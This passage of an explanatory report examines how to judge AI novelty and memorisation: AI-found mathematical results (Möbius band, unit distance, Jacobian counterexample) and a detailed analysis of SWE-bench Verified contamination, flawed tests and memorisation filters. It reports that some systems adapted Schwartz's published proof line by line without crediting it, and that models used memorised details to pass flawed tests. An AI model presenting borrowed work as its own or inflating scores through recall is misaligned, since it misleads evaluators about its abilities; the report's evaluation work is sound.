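| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Technical faults disrupted Momus and caused ProofCouncil to return nothing for one question. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten questions. The questions were harder than a random sample would have been, because the organisers had checked in a preliminary test that several leading models failed on all of them.

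A new problem may be solvable by adapting a published proof. In a 2025 paper, the geometer Richard Schwartz proved that a Möbius band made from a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he restated the problem for surfaces made of triangles that can stretch, so that the published theorem would not apply directly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Some followed the paper line by line and kept its labels, and none credited it for the argument. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. The solutions are therefore good evidence that the systems can adapt a proof, but only weak evidence that they can invent one. The test environment allowed systems to download papers, so they may have read the proof during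 the test instead of remembering it.

The fifth question gives better evidence of originality. The question was whether a certain equation for randomly fluctuating heat can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The mathematicians who posed it had taken four to five weeks to prove that the equation can't. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. It used known tools, but the referees considered the argument new.

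### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid does well. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all these distances 1. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways, Erdős got at least this many pairs, for some constant c:

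n^(1 + c/log log n)

The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it does so for every arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding arrangements of ever more points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Any such ε, however small, disproves the conjecture, and in a version that mathematicians later simplified it is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

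In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the proof at OpenAI's request and traced its ideas. Each grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from richer number systems and projected the result back onto the plane.

Much of this was already known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build the infinite sequences of number systems that the proof needs, and others had used them to pack spheres and design codes. The method for finding many suitable points resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step was to connect these pieces and apply number systems of ever higher degree (a measure of their complexity) to this problem in the plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that people could miss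 this step because the natural generalisation keeps one number system and takes more and more points from it. This gives Erdős's old bound again, so there is no sign that changing the system would help.

The nine disagree about how original this is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers suspects that a few short hints would have led an expert most of the way: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing degree. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group could have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one.

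Such estimates are unreliable once people have seen the answer. Before the model built its counterexample from number systems, Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to do the same and failed. He considered letting the degree increase but found the prospect daunting. His failed attempt is better evidence of the difficulty than a judgement made afterwards. The model therefore probably drew many of the components from its training data, but it could not have recalled their combination.

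### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends points close to that one to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, and so can be reversed.

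In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For example, at the second point the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

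Terence Tao argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that trial and error was very unlikely to find this map. For a typical map of this size, 1,329 coefficients would have to cancel to make the determinant constant, but a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Tao also gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics arise in three such ways:

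x³ − x = x(x² − 1) = (x − 1)(x² + x) = (x + 1)(x² − x)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear factor's root differs from the other two, it remains distinguishable from them when the cubic changes slightly, so nearby pairs still give different cubics. A counterexample needs both properties, but the pairs must also form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. They do so for one well-chosen slice, a fact that Tao calls a miracle and can't fully explain.

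The algebra of multiplying polynomials is standard, so the novelty lies in the map and in this unexpected property of the slice. Tao's post explains why the map works but not how Fable found it, so we can't tell from the post how closely the model followed earlier ideas. It is implausible that Fable recalled the finished answer, because a published counterexample would have settled a famous problem. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports asking Claude about the problem shortly after the announcement and being told that no counterexample existed. The human contribution is less clear. The announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and Fable with work leading to the map.

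### How to check a claim of novelty

1. Search the literature. First confirm that the problem as worded is the one its author meant. Then look for the result under other names, in contest archives and as a special case of broader theorems, and ask specialists in neighbouring fields. Repeat the search after publication, when more people will recognise the argument.
2. Have experts read the proof. For each main step, they should name the closest earlier result and say what had to change. It helps if they write down beforehand what would count as original, as First Proof's contributors did. Schwartz wrote that a correct solution unlike the published one would be "wildly" impressive, which made the later verdict easy.
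3. Examine the sources and tools. The tester needs the full logs, including every prompt and every page the system opened. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that Aletheia can search Google and browse the web, so its answers may draw on papers it has just read. Logs can't show what a model learned in training, so the developer should also search the training data for the key steps.
4. Count the attempts. The report should state how many problems the system tried, how many times it tried each one, and who chose the answer to publish. It should also disclose hints. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so he learned to make it think the problem was easier.

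### Successes without a denominator

A proof can be correct and new however many attempts the model made, but we need to know the number of attempts to judge the model's usual performance. Suppose two systems each produce five new proofs, one after trying 10 problems and the other after trying 1,000. Both can generalise, but the first solved half of its problems and the second solved 0.5%.

Feng and colleagues' four new results came from 700 problems, a rate of 0.6%. According to Quanta Magazine, another DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. The second team tried only problems that people had already written in formal logic, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure progress. Both are out of date, since OpenAI announced ten further results from a newer model in August. As Wood points out about the unit distance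 proof, a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof that was wrong. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

Even a reliable success rate on open problems wouldn't explain a score on an ordinary benchmark, where the same model may still repeat memorised answers. Companies may also use far more computation on a famous conjecture than on a test item, and may use a model the public can't access. Finding out how a model got its benchmark score requires tests on the benchmark's own items.

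## A worked case: judging scores on SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, the test of real Python bugs described earlier. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 80.8%. Researchers have applied several of the methods above to this test, so it is a good case for working out how much of a high score comes from memory.

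### How the test works

The 500 bugs come from twelve public projects, and the model starts with the project's code as it stood before the fix. Some of the hidden tests fail on this old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and must still pass afterwards. The hidden tests come from the same code change as the gold patch, which is not used directly in the grading.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unclear or had unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of those that passed. According to Epoch AI, most of the 500 are simple bugs in well-known projects. A model could also look up the fix during the test, which is different from remembering it. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs by blocking network access and deleting the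 project's later history.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. In another test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and had models rewrite them from the report and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the model's version also appear in the human version.

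| Source of the tasks | Models that named the right file (range of accuracy) | Highest overlap with the human code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer bugs in the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects, such as NumPy | Under 53% | 13.9% |

About a quarter of the reports mention the faulty file or something close to it, but the order stayed the same when Liang and colleagues left those out. They conclude that the models have memorised both particular tasks and the layout of the twelve projects.

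The difference between the top and bottom rows overstates the evidence for memorisation. OpenAI's reviewers kept tasks with clear reports, which make the file easier to guess, and the other projects may also have more files to choose from. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same projects and include none of the tasks that OpenAI selected. It is still imperfect, because OpenAI's reviewers had looked at many of the older tasks and rejected some as unclear. In this comparison, the ends of the accuracy ranges for naming the file differ by only 3 to 7 points, and with about 200 tasks in each group the standard error is about 5 points.

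The overlap in code is better evidence, because 28.7% is well above 18.2% in the same comparison. But most of a function usually existed before the bug fix, so a model can score well by remembering the project's old code. The result therefore shows that the models had memorised parts of these projects, but it is weaker evidence that they had memorised the fixes.

Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the code just before each change and checked whether they continued it exactly as in the human fix. The share of tasks with at least one exact match ranged from 11.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. A one-line change can be easy to guess, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on newer bugs, so we don't know how often models would produce an exact match without having seen the fix.

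### Fixes that were still in the code

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect on scores. It first tests whether a model trained on a project by checking whether the model can supply rare words from snippets that recur in the project's code, rather than whether it can recite the fix. Every closed model in the study passed this test for the SWE-bench projects.

They then check the project's code as it stood at the model's training cutoff. They count a fix as seen if it was still there, and as unseen if programmers had already removed it or rewritten it beyond recognition. On three open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen fixes with an AUC of about 0.9.

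The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by one system built on each model. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up about 14% of the unseen tasks but only 8% of the whole test, so the last column reweights the published counts to give the unseen tasks the same mix of difficulty as the whole test.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Unseen fixes | Fall in points | Fall at equal difficulty |
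|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 70.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8 | 74.7 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

More than half of the drop in score for Claude 4 Sonnet and Doubao-Seed comes from the unseen tasks being harder. The standard error of these drops is about 3 points, so only GPT-4's difficulty-adjusted drop is clearly larger than chance would explain.

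Wu and colleagues emphasise the tasks that take one to four hours, where the top ten systems' success rates fell by more than 20% in relative terms. There are only 42 such tasks. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of them (45%) and 9 of the 25 with unseen fixes (36%), so two more successes among those 25 would have nearly closed the gap. All ten systems' rates fell, but they were tested on the same few tasks, and seven of them use Claude 4 models.

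The comparison could also miss some memorisation. A model may have seen an "unseen" fix in an older copy of the project, in an online discussion or in the published benchmark, which includes the gold patches. The comparison could instead overstate memorisation if code that programmers later rewrote is harder to fix for reasons the time estimates don't capture.

Exposure to a fix often wasn't enough to solve the task. The top ten systems all failed on 30 tasks whose fixes they had seen, in 16 cases mainly because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. They all solved 61 tasks whose fixes they hadn't seen, though in 21 of those the bug report suggested a solution.

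### What three companies' models could recall

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. One reason is that models from three companies could reproduce parts of it.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much the other model recalled, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong recall, but it published an example from each model, and these differ in how much they prove:

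- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's ID number. It described the bug, which let user names end in a line break, and gave the corrected code with line numbers. It could hardly have done this without having memorised the task.
- GPT-5.2 got part of a bug report about logins with no user name. It named the right function and wrote the new condition, which also checks for a missing password. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check too early, before the code that looks for the user name under another label, such as an email address. Its version would reject those logins. The model seems to have remembered what the fix did but not exactly where it went.
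- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from the astronomy project Astropy word for word, including a comment. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in earlier copies of Astropy, and any model taking the test can read them in the project. This shows that the model had memorised Astropy's old code, not that it knew the fix.

The lack of a figure for how often such cases occur matters more than the examples. The closest figure is the 18% of tasks that Chen and colleagues reported, but there is no baseline from fresh bugs to compare it with.

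### How a flawed test can reward memory

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

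In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests depend on a detail that is missing from the bug report. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type labels when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so a programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for features that the report doesn't describe. In a task from the algebra project SymPy, the report describes one bug, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

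A model that remembers the project's later code has an advantage on these tasks, because it can use the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django setting called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django may have added this setting "around 4.1 or 4.2". This is good evidence that the model relied on something it learned in training. But that was a fact about Django's releases, which an experienced Django programmer might also know, and there is no sign that the model recalled the patch itself.

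An example with invented numbers shows how much this could affect scores. Two models are equally good at programming, and each solves 90% of the 418 tasks that OpenAI didn't find to be flawed. Neither has memorised a whole fix. On the 82 flawed tasks, a model passes 90% of the time if it has memorised the required detail and 5% of the time if it hasn't. If one model has memorised none of these details and the other has memorised them for half of the flawed tasks, they score 76% and 83%. The 7-point gap comes entirely from the memorised details.

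OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder tasks on which the same questioning had found fewer and weaker signs of recall. It has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some of these flaws don't reward memory, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes and a model gains nothing by remembering the real fix.

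### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview card that it found signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced its helper functions exactly. However, Anthropic argues that memorisation doesn't explain the model's improvement over Opus 4.6.

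To show this, Anthropic had a version of Claude compare every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised the gold patch. This judge looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task for all models and recalculated the scores.

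Any single cutoff would be arbitrary, so Anthropic tried the full range. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 at every cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each test, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where the lead was originally 13.1 points, it would therefore still be at least 9.6 points.

### A lead from memory can pass the same filter

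Varying the cutoff doesn't help if the judge misses most of the memorised solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model solves 80 of a test's 100 tasks. A newer one is no better at programming but has memorised the fixes for 13 more, so it solves 93. It usually rewrites the memorised fixes, and the judge detects only some of the rewritten ones.

A moderate filter removes 10 tasks, of which both models solved 6, the newer model solved 3 from memory and neither solved 1. A strict filter removes 30 tasks, of which both models solved 22, the newer model solved 5 from memory and neither solved 3.

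| Filter | Tasks left | Older model | Newer model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80.0% | 93.0% | 13.0 |
| Moderate | 90 | 82.2% | 93.3% | 11.1 |
| Strict | 70 | 82.9% | 94.3% | 11.4 |

The lead remains after both filters, although all of it comes from memory. As filtering gets stricter, the newer model's score stays nearly level while the older model's rises. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own results and accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks that the filter flagged.

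The effect of the filter depends on two quantities:

lead after filtering = lead before · (1 − s) / (1 − r)

Here r is the share of all tasks that the filter removes, and s is the share it removes of the tasks that make up the lead. Removing tasks that both models solved makes the lead larger, because the same difference is divided by fewer tasks. So removing tasks that any model may have memorised isn't necessarily the cautious choice that Anthropic describes.

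With Anthropic's figures for the 0.7 cutoff, s is at most about 38%. If the judge catches 90% of memorised solutions, memorisation can account for at most about 42% of the lead. If it catches only 38%, memorisation could account for the whole lead. Anthropic doesn't report what share of memorised solutions its judge catches, so the analysis can't rule out either case.

The judge probably misses many cases of memorisation. An agent may remember only which file to change, or what the fix has to do, and write the rest itself. When the hidden tests require a particular name, every successful patch contains it, so the name gives the judge little evidence of memorisation. Anthropic could measure the catch rate by fine-tuning a model on the gold patches for a random half of the tasks. Some of the model's extra successes on that half would come from memory, and Anthropic could count how many of them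 the judge flags.

OpenAI's audit gives another reason for caution. It found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks, which leaves 418 others. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones, where memory helps most. Opus 4.6 solved 404 tasks, so it could have reached its score without passing any flawed ones. Passing flawed tasks doesn't prove that Mythos Preview used memory, because a strong model may guess from the project's conventions what a test requires, and o3 may have solved some of these tasks occasionally. Comparing Mythos Preview's scores on the 82 flawed tasks and the other 56 in the audit would show whether it does suspiciously well on the flawed ones.

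### Other evidence for a real improvement

Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview improved on private coding tests that are not in any training data. This could be the best evidence available, but Anthropic doesn't give the scores or say how many tasks the tests contain, so outsiders can't compare the gain on private tests with the gain on public ones.

Some published results support a real improvement. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training cutoff, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. This makes a large gain in programming plausible, though it can't show how large. Mythos Preview's lead was bigger on SWE-bench Pro (77.8% against 53.4%) than on Verified. The system card says that Pro's solutions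 have not leaked publicly, but that is hard to reconcile with the signs of memorisation that Anthropic found on Pro.

Anthropic used a stronger method for a test of reading scientific charts. It found most of the questions and answers in its training data, then wrote altered versions of 100 items that had different answers but were about as hard. Mythos Preview did better on the altered items than on the originals, so it probably relied little on memorised answers. Anthropic didn't report a similar experiment for SWE-bench.

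Anthropic's later *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, and Claude Opus 5, from July, still include SWE-bench Verified but have no separate section on contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, drops the test. It reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, without a threshold analysis, and 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Anthropic found that DeepSWE's hidden tests also rejected some valid solutions, so writing new tasks doesn't solve the problem of unfair grading.

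### How much of a high score is memory?

Many of the tasks almost certainly appeared in models' training data. The projects are public and popular, many of the fixes are still in their code, and models from three companies have reproduced details of the tasks.

There is also evidence that models rely on memory, but for fewer tasks. In the edit_only case, a model used remembered information to meet a requirement it would have struggled to guess. Memory probably matters most on tasks like this, where fixing the reported bug isn't enough to pass. No one has published a count of the tasks that a model solved only because of what it remembered.

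The size of the effect is the least certain part. For the strong 2025 models in the table, comparing seen and unseen fixes on tasks of equal difficulty suggests that scores are inflated by about 1 to 4 points, though this could be chance. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, scores fell by 6 to 14 points, but the disguise also took away ordinary familiarity with the code. If memory of the fixes adds between 1 and 14 points, a model that scores 80% would still solve at least 66% of the tasks without it.

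Nobody has published either experiment for Mythos Preview, so its 93.9% can't be corrected in the same way. Its 13-point lead over Opus 4.6 is small enough that memorisation could account for much of it, although the olympiad result makes it likely that the model is at least somewhat better. The test can still distinguish a model that solves 20% of these tasks from one that solves 80%, but it can't reliably rank two models that both score above 80%, because the effect of differences in what they remember could easily be larger than the gap between their scores.
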